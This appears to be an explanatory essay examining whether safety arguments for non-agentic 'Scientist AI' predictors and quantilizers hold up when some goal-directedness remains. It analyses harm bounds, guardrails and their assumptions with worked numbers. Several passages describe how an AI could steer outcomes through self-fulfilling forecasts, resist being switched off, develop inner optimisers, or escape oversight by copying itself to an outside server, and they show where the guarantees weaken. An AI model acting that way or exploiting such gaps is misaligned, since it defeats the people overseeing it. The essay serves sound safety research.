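# How much goal-directedness a safety argument for non-agentic AI can tolerate

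## Why a claim of "no goals" becomes a claim about how much

Non-agentic AI is artificial intelligence that answers questions or makes predictions without pursuing outcomes of its own. A weather model, for example, computes the chance of rain without favouring rain over sunshine. An agent observes its surroundings and acts on them to bring about an outcome. Leading AI companies now put much of their effort into agents that plan and carry out whole tasks. Some researchers would rather build AI that has knowledge but no goals.

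The safety argument for non-agentic AI concerns loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want and people can no longer stop it. A system without goals has no such conflict, however much it knows. Other dangers remain, since such a system can still be wrong about a drug, and a person with bad aims can still ask it how to make a poison.

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, provides terms for describing an "end". A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses an output in each situation. For example, a delivery robot's policy might include turning left at a certain corner 90% of the time and right 10% of the time. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it does not. An instrumental goal is one that serves another goal. Suppose the robot delivers 90% of its parcels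 when it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that somebody switches it off first. Its average utility is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and blocking the off-switch would raise that to 0.9. The robot would gain this 0.18 even though its utility function assigns no value to survival itself. A floor-mopping robot with the same success rate and the same chance of being switched off would gain just as much.

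The worry extends to goals in general, not only bad ones. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it as steps towards almost any other goal. The essay uses "seeking" as shorthand for how a system behaves after training, without assuming consciousness. Goal-directedness in that sense is the extent to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about particular outcomes.

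### Scientist AI and its three pillars

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a non-agentic design called Scientist AI, which the nonprofit LawZero is now building. A world model generates causal theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine, which the team later called the Predictor, estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The Predictor can help scientists, and it can also screen actions proposed by other AI systems. It estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, and a rule outside the Predictor, called the guardrail, blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

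The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a claim deserves after the evidence has updated a starting estimate. Suppose one bank in a hundred fails in a given month, and a certain kind of leaked memo turns up at 90% of the banks about to fail and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 banks, 9 that fail and 99 that survive would have the memo, so a bank with the memo fails with probability 9/108, or 8.3%.

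Safety researchers often express such numbers as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. Seeing the memo raises the log-odds of failure from −4.6 to −2.4. The increase of 2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9, because the memo is nine times as common before failures as it is when no failure follows. Log-odds are measured in nats, and adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. They are useful for rare disasters because a tenfold rise in a small probability adds about 2.3 nats, whether the rise is from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand or from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

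Bengio and colleagues say that agency depends on affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness, and that each is a matter of degree. Other accounts of agency use more dimensions. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the world. A goal-directed agent, in their definition, "breaks an a priori symmetry" by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) is not goal-directed if it is scored in training only on the accuracy of its probabilities, but they say it does have a preference if the training artificially gives one class double weight.

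In the last example, doubling the weight on "fails" doubles the odds that a fully trained classifier reports, so the figure for the bank with the memo rises from 8.3% to 15.4%, a shift of 0.69 nats. A weight of 1.01 raises it to 8.4%, a shift of 0.01 nats. Both weights break the symmetry, and the definition doesn't specify a point between 1 and 2 where a preference begins.

The 2025 paper claims that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the dangers it describes, so "eliminating any one property" is enough to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. It states no corresponding result for weakening a property. The proposed design is supposed to eliminate goal-directedness and also greatly reduce affordances, because the paper argues that safety needs redundancy when agency "is not binary but comes in degrees". The design leaves intelligence alone,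 since that is the point of the product.

Later descriptions vary in how strong a claim they make. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) says that removing a pillar "substantially reduces" the associated risks, and it aims for a "marked lack of goal-directedness", which is a matter of degree. Four months later, LawZero's public announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), described an AI that predicts "without pursuing goals of its own", which sounds like no goal-directedness at all. The technical paper behind that announcement, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), instead bounds the chance that training yields a system whose residual harm exceeds a set level.

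Fornasiere and colleagues support the pillar claim by arguing that a system with vast affordances and no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. That seems right if the system has no goals at all. A system with a weak goal has a weak reason to use its affordances in a particular direction, but the danger is not necessarily small.

### Why zero is hard to show

There is a decent argument that a Predictor could end up with no goals. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a network starts from random settings, where a coherent goal is very unlikely, and that the posterior it trains towards has no preferences either. In between, they want training to be "consequence invariant", meaning that the network never receives any signal about the downstream effects of a prediction. Without that signal, training has no direct way to favour predictions that steer events.

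But Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that the trained network will only approximate the ideal solution. If its errors are random, they amount to noise, but if they lean the same way across many questions, the network behaves as though it had a mild preference, whatever the cause.

Even the authors' own argument against hidden agendas leaves them a small influence on predictions. A theory in the world model might explain the data and also contain instructions to pursue a goal. The authors respond that longer theories start with less weight. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" (6.9 nats) cut a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more bits. But if ten bits were enough, and the theory fitted the data equally well with and without the agenda, the agenda would still slightly change the prediction. If the version without it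 gave an event a 30% probability and the version with it gave 100%, their weighted average would be 30.07%. The authors add that an agenda would probably make predictions worse, which would lower its weight further, though not to zero.

Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder to dismiss. Suppose that publishing a 5% forecast of a bank's failure keeps depositors calm, and 5% of such banks fail, while publishing a 60% forecast starts a run, and 60% fail. Both forecasts are accurate, so a preference of any strength could determine which one the Predictor gives. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the Predictor about a hypothetical world in which its answer has no influence. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest breaking ties with a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the forecast that commits to the least about the future. They also describe evaluating the hypothetical questions accurately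 as an open problem.

In the online comments on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader objected to an "overly sharp distinction" between agents and everything else. The reader argued that a program trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes an agent as soon as somebody relabels its outputs as moves. A second commenter replied with a spectrum of training methods. At one end is a system that learns from a company's share price over years of action, and at the other is a system whose training depends only on its outputs, not on their effects. Dangerous agents seemed much less likely to this commenter at the second end, but might still arise there by accident because "we don't understand enough to rule that out". The first reader accepted the spectrum, and by then the two were arguing about how likely dangerous agents were.

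A test that finds no steering can only put an upper limit on how often it occurs. If 3,000 representative questions turn up no sign of steering, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it occurs on fewer than one question in a thousand, but only for questions like those tested. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues add that implicit agency "may not even be detectable" from what a system states. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good aims as capability grows, since behaving well may also serve a system's bad aims.

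A goal-directedness score of zero is ambiguous. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss the standard example of a mouse in a maze, whose goal-directedness is measured by how well the hypothesis "it is after the cheese" predicts its route. Without the cheese, every route serves the goal equally well, so the score is zero for any mouse, hungry or not. From this and other cases they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. A safety argument may not need to worry about a conclusion that strong, since a score that depends on a model can still be informative, as credit scores are to lenders assessing the risk of default. But a claim of zero goal-directedness always needs to specify the measure and the setting.

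A developer can therefore hope to defend a threshold claim, namely that the system's goal-directedness is below a stated level and that the risk below that level is acceptable. The goal-directedness that remains is called residual goal-directedness.

### A scale, a cut-off and a curve

A threshold claim needs a scale for placing the system, a cut-off on that scale, and a curve that links positions on the scale to harm. Developers and regulators face the same problem with other dangers. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish limits on risk itself from limits on something easier to measure, such as a model's capabilities. American aviation rules limit risk itself, stating that a failure that prevents continued safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's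 yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Nobody can yet estimate AI risk that precisely, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk limits, use them to help choose capability limits, and then rely mainly on the capability limits for decisions. Companies would connect the two with a risk model, which maps the pathways from a risk factor to harm. A limit on goal-directedness would also need a risk model to connect it to a risk limit.

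The first two parts are easy to build without the third. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades a system's purpose in levels, starting at 0, and uses the levels as governance thresholds. At level 0, the system has no goal representation and merely reacts. This describes behaviour but gives no probability of harm. Company policy can have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for attaching no probabilities to its stated risk tolerances, even though it defines severe harm quite concretely, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

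Together, the three parts determine the cut-off, so it is no longer a matter of taste. Write g for goal-directedness, c for capability and H(g, c) for the probability of serious harm in a year. If people will tolerate a probability h, the cut-off is the highest g for which H(g, c) is at most h at that value and at every lower one. The cut-off therefore depends on the shape of H. Three example shapes follow, using invented numbers in which g runs from 0 to 1 and h is 0.1%.

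If the harm curve is a cliff, harm stays close to zero up to some edge, say g = 0.05, and then jumps to 20%. A residue of 0.01 is harmless, and reducing it further doesn't help. But the edge has to be located precisely, because a small measurement error near it could hide a large increase in harm. One reason to expect a cliff is that a harmful long-term plan needs many steps to succeed together. If a plan has 20 independent steps and each succeeds half the time under a weak drive, the whole plan succeeds about once in a million tries. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 12% of the time. The self-fulfilling forecast shows that the edge can also be at zero, in which case no residue is small enough to be safe.

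Measurement errors matter less when the chance of harm rises in a straight line with goal-directedness. If H = 0.1 × g, a residue of 0.01 brings a 0.1% chance of harm, and half the residue brings half the chance. A 10% error in measuring g produces only a 10% error in the estimate of harm. But any residue above zero brings some chance of harm, so the cut-off of 0.01 reflects only how much harm people have agreed to accept.

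The worrying case is one in which the same amount of goal-directedness carries more risk as capability grows. Suppose the slope of the line relating the two doubles with each step in capability. A residue of 0.01 carries a 0.1% risk at the start but a 3.2% risk after five steps, and the cut-off falls from 0.01 to about 0.0003. A system that passed its safety review can therefore become unacceptable even if its goal-directedness hasn't changed.

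For agents that maximise rewards, Bengio and colleagues argue for something like this last shape, based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They tell the (apocryphal) story of a nail factory that met a quota for the number of nails by making tiny useless ones, and then met a quota for weight by making huge useless ones. The harder a system optimises an imperfect stand-in for what people want, the further the results can be from what they want. Bengio and colleagues expect both the likelihood and the severity of such failures to rise with capability; if each doubles, expected harm quadruples. This argument concerns systems that optimise in earnest, and it is much less clear how far it applies to a 0.01-nat lean in a Predictor.

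The residue, however, should shrink as Scientist AI improves, because more computing power should bring the Predictor closer to the correct posterior. The slope and the residue then both change with capability, and harm is proportional to their product. If a gain in capability doubles the slope, for example, harm falls only if the same gain cuts the residue by more than half. A commenter on the 2025 paper added that a less agentic method may need more computing power to reach a given level of ability, and that the extra computing power may bring some agency back. The commenter left open whether anyone could work out the net effect without experiments.

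So the same three questions apply to any formal argument, measure or experiment used to support a threshold claim. Where on its scale could the threshold sit, and what justifies putting it there? Does greater capability amplify a small residue of goal-directedness? And do values on the scale correspond in a known way to the probability or size of harm?

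## The Scientist AI safety theorem, which sets its limit on harm

The formal safety argument for Scientist AI defines its limit in terms of harm and does not measure goal-directedness. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it would raise the chance of a specified disaster by more than a set amount. They prove that training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor, provided that dangerous Predictors are rare among random networks and that training doesn't favour them much. The proof is three lines long, so the argument depends almost entirely on those two conditions.

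### Training without feedback from outcomes

Suppose a city calls off an evacuation because of a Predictor's forecast that a flood is unlikely. Under consequence-invariant training, what happens next cannot influence that Predictor, because the network learns from a fixed dataset. If the flood comes, the developers may add it to a larger dataset as another event for a later Predictor to explain, but they may not use the outcome to decide which saved versions of the network to keep. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of actions, including its own answers. Its score depends only on how close those forecasts come to the Bayesian posterior.

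Bengio and colleagues express this mathematically as a symmetry. The possible futures are shuffled while the past stays fixed, so that each future trades places with one that was equally likely before any data came in. Training is consequence-invariant if this shuffle doesn't change how it updates the network. A training rule that rewarded one of two equally likely futures would fail, because swapping the futures would also swap which one it rewarded. They prove that the exact posterior satisfies this condition. A partly trained network usually doesn't, because its errors are asymmetric, so they impose the condition on the training process rather than on each network produced during training.

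The main example is a random walk. A marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the Predictor announces, and a Predictor could use its forecasts to steer the marker.

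Swapping left and right changes nothing in this small world, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat mirror-image positions in mirror-image ways. If it assigns a 60% chance to a step right at position 5, it must assign a 40% chance to a step right at position −5. It therefore can't steer the marker to +10 from every position, because that would require pushing right at both 5 and −5.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that steering the marker towards zero doesn't break the rule. A Predictor can announce 25% whenever the marker is to the right of zero and 75% whenever it is to the left. In the long run, the marker is then one step from zero on average, whereas an unsteered marker would typically be about 80 steps away after 10,000 moves. Pushing the marker away from zero on both sides also satisfies the rule. If the disaster occurred when the marker reached 100 in either direction,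 a Predictor that pushed outwards would cause it in about 200 moves on average, compared with 10,000 for an unsteered marker.

The protection grows with the number of symmetries in the world. If the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point, no position is special, so a consequence-invariant Predictor can't favour any of them. But it is hard to name an equally likely mirror image of "people lose the ability to switch the system off", and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse whether such outcomes have one. In their safety argument, consequence-invariance only removes any direct reward for harmful steering, and the rest of the protection depends on dangerous Predictors being rare.

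### When a Predictor counts as dangerous

The designers first name a harmful event, H. In one of the paper's examples, H is an AI system reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Before each answer goes out, the guardrail gets two more estimates from the Predictor: the log-odds of H if the system releases the answer and the log-odds if it stays silent. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by α or more, the guardrail withholds it.

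Another limit, A_safe, applies to the deployment as a whole. A Predictor counts as dangerous if running it with its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with never answering. Both probabilities come from the exact posterior, so a Predictor can't pass by underestimating its own harm. Silence is a sensible baseline for a research assistant, but less so for a system that warns hospitals about failing equipment. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

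Many small additions can together exceed A_safe even if each one stays under α. If 1,000 answers each add 0.01 nats and the additions sum, the total is 10 nats. That multiplies the odds of H by 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into a 2.2% risk. Anyone deploying the system would have to show how the limit on each answer keeps the total under A_safe, for example by dividing A_safe among a fixed number of answers. With A_safe = 1 and a million answers, each answer could add only a millionth of a nat.

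The harm that A_safe = 1 permits depends on the background probability of H, because one nat multiplies the odds by 2.72. If the background probability is one in a million, the limit permits 2.7 in a million. If it is 1%, the limit permits 2.7%, and the increase is nearly 10,000 times as large. A regulator who tolerates a fixed probability of H would therefore have to choose A_safe to suit the background. To keep the total below 0.1%, A_safe could be 6.9 nats for a background of one in a million but only 0.69 nats for a background of 0.05%, and no value would work for a background of 1% because it already exceeds the total.

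The limit is looser for very rare disasters because the definition treats any probability below a small floor as equal to the floor, to avoid infinite log-odds. With a floor of one in a million, a disaster with a background probability of one in a billion could become 2,700 times as likely without breaching the limit of A_safe = 1.

The definition doesn't mention goals. Suppose a Predictor picks whichever self-fulfilling forecasts make chess more popular. If the popularity of chess has no effect on H, the Predictor passes, however strongly it steers. It would fail if its steering also made the system harder to shut down and H covered that. A Predictor with no goal also fails if its errors happen to add up to the same harm.

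A_safe is therefore calibrated by construction to risk, at least as measured under the exact posterior. But it doesn't give a cut-off for residual goal-directedness, because that would require a curve relating goal-directedness to harm, which the theorem doesn't supply.

### The bound and its proof

Training involves chance, starting with the network's random initial settings, so it produces a probability distribution over Predictors. Write ν_0 for that distribution at the start and ν_t for the distribution after t steps. The loss is the score that training tries to reduce. It is zero for the exact posterior and positive for every other Predictor. Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into loss bands, each containing the Predictors whose losses fall in the same narrow interval, and define two constants:

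- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band at the start of training.
- C_bad is a cap on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

The theorem says that, at every step of training,

ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To prove it, split the probability of a dangerous Predictor by loss band, B:

ν_t(dangerous) = Σ_B ν_t(dangerous | B) × ν_t(B)

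By the definition of C_bad, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad times what it was at the start. By the definition of R_shell, the starting fraction is at most R_shell. Hence

ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ_B ν_t(B) = C_bad × R_shell,

because the probabilities of the bands sum to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the start one Predictor in ten million is dangerous in the high-loss band and one in a billion in the low-loss band. R_shell is then 10^-7. If training multiplies the dangerous fraction by at most 50, the chance of producing a dangerous Predictor is at most five in a million. If 99% of training runs end in the low-loss band, treating the bands separately gives a tighter bound of about one in ten million. An appendix to the paper develops a bound of this kind.

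The theorem requires C_bad to be finite, which is a weak condition. With finitely many bands, some finite C_bad always exists, since training can't raise any fraction above 100%. The bound is useful only if C_bad is small enough. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is a billion, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 1.

Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training never receives a signal about which Predictors are dangerous. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if danger correlated with something that affects training, such as the size of the gradients used to update the network. The researchers suggest checking whether such features predict danger among Predictors with similar losses.

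The bound also limits the overall risk. If the background and C_bad × R_shell are each one in a million and A_safe = 1, the total chance of H is at most 3.7 in a million, even if every dangerous Predictor is certain to cause H.

### How rare dangerous Predictors are

To argue that R_shell is small, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe psychological harm to many initially healthy users. They expect such harm to require a long period of gradual influence, during which the Predictor wrongly passes one harmful reply after another. With 100 users and 100 critical replies for each, the Predictor must make 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000. They present this as a rough illustration and note that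 the theorem doesn't assume independence.

Treating a network's errors as independent is unrealistic, because the same network judges every conversation and similar conversations tend to get similar scores. If each error with one user also occurs with the other 99, only 100 independent errors remain and the fraction rises to 10^-200. In the extreme case, a single mechanism produces all 10,000 errors. For example, the network might never have learned to count emotional dependence as harm. If one Predictor in a million starts with such a mechanism, these Predictors must make up at least that proportion of some loss band, so R_shell is at least 10^-6 however many errors the mechanism produces. With a C_bad of 1,000, the lowest upper bound the theorem could then give on the chance of a dangerous Predictor is 0.1%.

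The guardrail rule itself could provide one such mechanism. The rule compares two harm estimates, and a network that answers 50% to every question gives the same estimate for releasing a reply as for withholding it. Read literally, the rule would then pass everything, including all 10,000 harmful replies. Nobody would deploy such a poor predictor, and a cap on the absolute harm estimate would catch it. But R_shell is the worst fraction in any band, including the high-loss bands that contain untrained networks, so such networks could make the simple version of the bound useless. They would affect the version that treats each band separately much less.

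In the appendix, Bengio and colleagues replace independent errors with geometry. Think of the difference between a Predictor and the exact posterior as an arrow with d components, one for each way of being wrong, of which m matter for H. Let v be the share of the arrow's squared length that lies in those m components. If the arrow points in a random direction, v averages m/d, and the chance that it reaches some higher value v_bad is at most

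exp[−(d/2) × D], where D = v_bad ln(v_bad/b) + (1 − v_bad) ln((1 − v_bad)/(1 − b)) and b = m/d.

With d = 10,000 and m = 100, the average share is 1%. If the disaster requires a share of 5%, D is 0.0413 and the bound is about 10^-90. If it requires only 2%, D is 0.0039 and the bound is about 3 × 10^-9. If it requires only 1.5%, the bound is 0.4%. The argument thus depends heavily on the value of v_bad, which the paper does not give.

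The full bound also has three correction terms, which account for the number of error patterns that could cause H, the differences between real starting networks and random arrows, and the accidental effect of training. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of the number of patterns and the training term to grow in proportion to m, not d. Suppose each equals m, or 100 nats, and ignore the starting-network term. For v_bad = 5%, the geometry contributes 206 nats of protection and the corrections subtract 200, so the bound weakens from 10^-90 to about 0.2%. For v_bad = 2%, the geometry contributes only 20 nats, which is less than the corrections subtract, so the bound is useless.

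They expect d, roughly the number of questions that the Predictor can answer, to be far larger than 10,000. That would help a great deal if v_bad stayed at 5%. But if v_bad remained at twice the average share, raising d to a million would leave the bound at 4 × 10^-9, almost where it was. Giving harm questions a lot of weight in training would help keep v_bad up, because errors on them would then make up more of the loss. The paper requires this weight to be "non-negligible" but doesn't give a figure.

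Bengio and colleagues also warn that real errors may not point in random directions. If a network's errors mostly vary along 1,000 directions, and these include all 100 that matter for H, the average share is 10%, so a v_bad of 5% would rule out almost nothing.

### Inner optimisers, quick disasters and unknown constants

An inner optimiser is a goal-pursuing process that arises inside a network although nobody trained it to have a goal. Readers of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argued about how likely this is to happen. One pointed out that developers normally build a predictor by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, which doesn't seem to need any goal. The reply was that the best-fitting model may well be a consequentialist (a system that chooses its outputs for their effects), because consequentialists are more general than rules of thumb.

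Bengio and colleagues answer that it doesn't matter where the errors come from. An inner optimiser would still have to produce a long, coordinated series of false safety judgements, and such patterns are rare within a loss band. They add that the Predictor can work through explicit intermediate statements, scoring each for truth, so a hidden plan would either appear in those statements or reduce its accuracy. They accept that a network might encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

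The answer works well against errors that coincide by chance, but it is less convincing against an inner optimiser, a single mechanism that would make many errors at once. Counting the errors each optimiser would make doesn't help to estimate how often random starts and training produce one.

The rarity argument also weakens when a disaster needs few errors. Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to harms that require many wrong answers or very large errors. In the geometric bound, a disaster that depends on two components instead of 100, and requires five times their average share, has a bound of 1.7% instead of 10^-90. Some of the events they have in mind may need only a few errors. For example, they mention that a system could escape oversight by copying itself to an outside server, which might require a guardrail to approve only a few commands.

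The paper acknowledges that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by searching a narrow loss band and finding many dangerous Predictors. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million random draws from the band. Low-loss bands are especially hard to sample, because a network with random settings almost never predicts well.

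Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start as a pre-trained language model. If a developer fine-tuned one anyway, R_shell would have to describe networks near that language model, and that model might already have learned to imitate human goals.

### Harm as the posterior judges it

Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely on a simpler result. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so the harm it adds approaches the harm the exact posterior would add behind the same guardrail. If that amount is within A_safe, the system is safe in the limit. The result doesn't cover the intermediate Predictors produced during training, where some goal-directedness would be most likely to remain.

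Both the fallback and the theorem need the exact posterior to be safe behind its guardrail. The theorem needs this because, if the posterior were dangerous, Predictors very close to it would probably be dangerous too, and R_shell would be close to 1 in the lowest loss band. The definition of a dangerous Predictor also uses the posterior to measure harm. If none of the posterior's theories include a certain kind of cyberattack, it will assign no added risk to a Predictor that makes the attack possible. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards as a separate question, which their theorems don't settle.

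An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), dealt with the true probability of harm more directly. It describes a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. The committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the correct member's, so it cannot understate the danger, as a majority vote could. In practice, the system would have to drop implausible theories first, or some far-fetched theory would block every action.

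Their method ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction c of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Suppose the correct theory starts with probability P. The chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ × P is at most δ, even if the distribution of the data keeps changing. So if c is smaller than δ × P, the correct theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays in the set, the highest harm estimate in the set is no lower than the true probability of harm. With P = 1/1,000 and δ = 5%, c has to be below 1/20,000, which may let in many unlikely theories.

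The guardrail was tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms and 1,024 possible payout rules. The machine exploded if a reward was too high. When c was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the player earned little. When c was close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At middle values of c, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. Even a guardrail that used the true payout rule allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10% per move, since 25 moves at a 10% risk each bring a 93% chance of an explosion.

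The proof requires the correct theory to be among the hypotheses, with a starting probability above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of this earlier bound, objects that checking this condition would mean checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what a safety guarantee was meant to provide, and that the guarantee disappears if the condition fails. That seems right about the harm bound. Bengio and colleagues note that, even then, the posterior would settle on the theories closest to the truth if the data are independent and come from a fixed source. But a theory can fit nearly all the data and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

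The three-line proof of the 2026 theorem doesn't require a correct theory, because the theorem measures harm by the posterior's own estimates. The paper's separate argument for accuracy does require one, and so, in practice, does applying the theorem to actual harm. The newer work also makes progress on a question the earlier paper left open, which is what happens when a network only approximates the posterior.

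The critique's other objection is that no theorem about training can stop people from building an agent around a Predictor. The 2026 paper's guarantee doesn't cover such agents or misuse. In an April 2026 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics could cover an agent built on the Predictor, which would choose actions based on how likely each one is to achieve a user's goal safely. He also said that a small group using AI to seize power now seems more likely to him than loss of control.

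### Whether greater capability helps

Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor closer to the posterior has less room for harmful errors, in contrast to the usual worry that capability amplifies misalignment. The geometric bound gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the loss is the squared length of the arrow, and a disaster requires errors that make up 2% of it. If training halves the loss, errors of the same size make up 4%, and the bound falls from 3 × 10^-9 to about 5 × 10^-57. The main theorem doesn't reflect this improvement, because its constants have to cover every loss band and every step of training.

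Greater capability could also weaken the bound, although this is an inference and not a result in the paper. People rely more on a better forecaster and consult it about bigger decisions, so a smaller error may do the same damage. Suppose that each answer becomes twice as influential and errors half the size are enough for the disaster. The squared length of those errors is then a quarter of what it was. If the loss has only halved, the required share drops from 2% to 1%, which is the average for a random arrow, and the bound rules out nothing. To keep the required share at 2%, the loss would have to fall to a quarter of what it was. The paper doesn't estimate how quickly influence or loss changes as Predictors improve.

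## Quantilizers and imitation, where a limit comes with a proof

The safety bound for Scientist AI multiplies R_shell, the starting share of dangerous Predictors, by C_bad, a cap on how much training can increase that share. Nobody can compute either number. A quantilizer has a bound of the same form, but its designer chooses the cap. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper as an alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest expected utility.

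A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which is reference behaviour that people consider tolerably safe. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser. So q can serve as a scale of goal-directedness, with the goal influencing behaviour more as q gets smaller.

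Suppose a company wants a plan to raise its profits, and the base distribution consists of a million equally likely plans of the kind human managers write. One of them would crash the stock market, which the utility function ignores. If that plan is also the most profitable, a maximiser will choose it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top 10,000 plans, so it chooses the crash with probability one in 10,000. That is 100 times the base probability of one in a million, and no ranking of the plans can make it higher.

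### Why the cost is at most 1/q times the base cost

Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for its cost. The quantilizer drops everything outside the best fraction q and scales up the rest until the probabilities sum to 1. This multiplies each remaining probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If costs are never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

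Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of the base distribution. If a disaster costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected cost is the probability of the disaster.

The proof doesn't use the utility function, so the bound holds even if nobody knows what the system is optimizing for, which is usually the case with residual goal-directedness. It also holds for any system, quantilizer or not, that never makes an output more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does.

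This justifies a cut-off for q. If the base probability of disaster is p and people tolerate a probability of h, then q must be at least p/h. With p at one in a million and h at 0.1%, any q of at least 0.001 is acceptable.

The quantilizer also gets the highest expected utility of any method that keeps this bound for every possible cost function. A method that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution would break the bound if that action carried all the cost. Methods that keep the bound therefore do best by raising the probabilities of the top-ranked actions to this limit, as a quantilizer does.

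The guarantee can fail without the condition that costs are never negative. Suppose half of ordinary business decisions do $1 million of hidden harm and the other half do $1 million of hidden good. Managers who decide as usual break even on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could choose only from the harmful half and lose $1 million per decision. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proved that a guarantee still holds if the hidden benefits are bounded. If the hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

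Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulations with flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward when the real aim was to hop a long way. In all three, agents trained to maximise the flawed score did well on it but badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers beat them. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two simulations. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only simulation where the guarantee applied, though the theorem is about exact quantilizers and Carey's were neural networks that had learned from samples of human play.

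### How the limit wears out over several steps

Suppose a harm requires nine particular choices in a row, and the base distribution makes each of them one time in ten. The harm then has a base probability of 10^-9. A system that quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.1 can raise each probability from 10% to 100%, if the necessary option always ranks in the best tenth. This multiplies the harm's probability by 10^9, making it certain. Even at q = 0.5, which only discards the worse half of the options, 30 steps can multiply a harm's probability by about a billion.

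Harms that each come from a single action don't have this problem. If each of nine decisions could cause its own accident with a base probability of one in a million, q = 0.1 raises the expected number of accidents from nine in a million to at most 90 in a million, still a factor of ten. The limit weakens for harms that depend on a coordinated series of choices, and a system would probably need such a series to escape human control.

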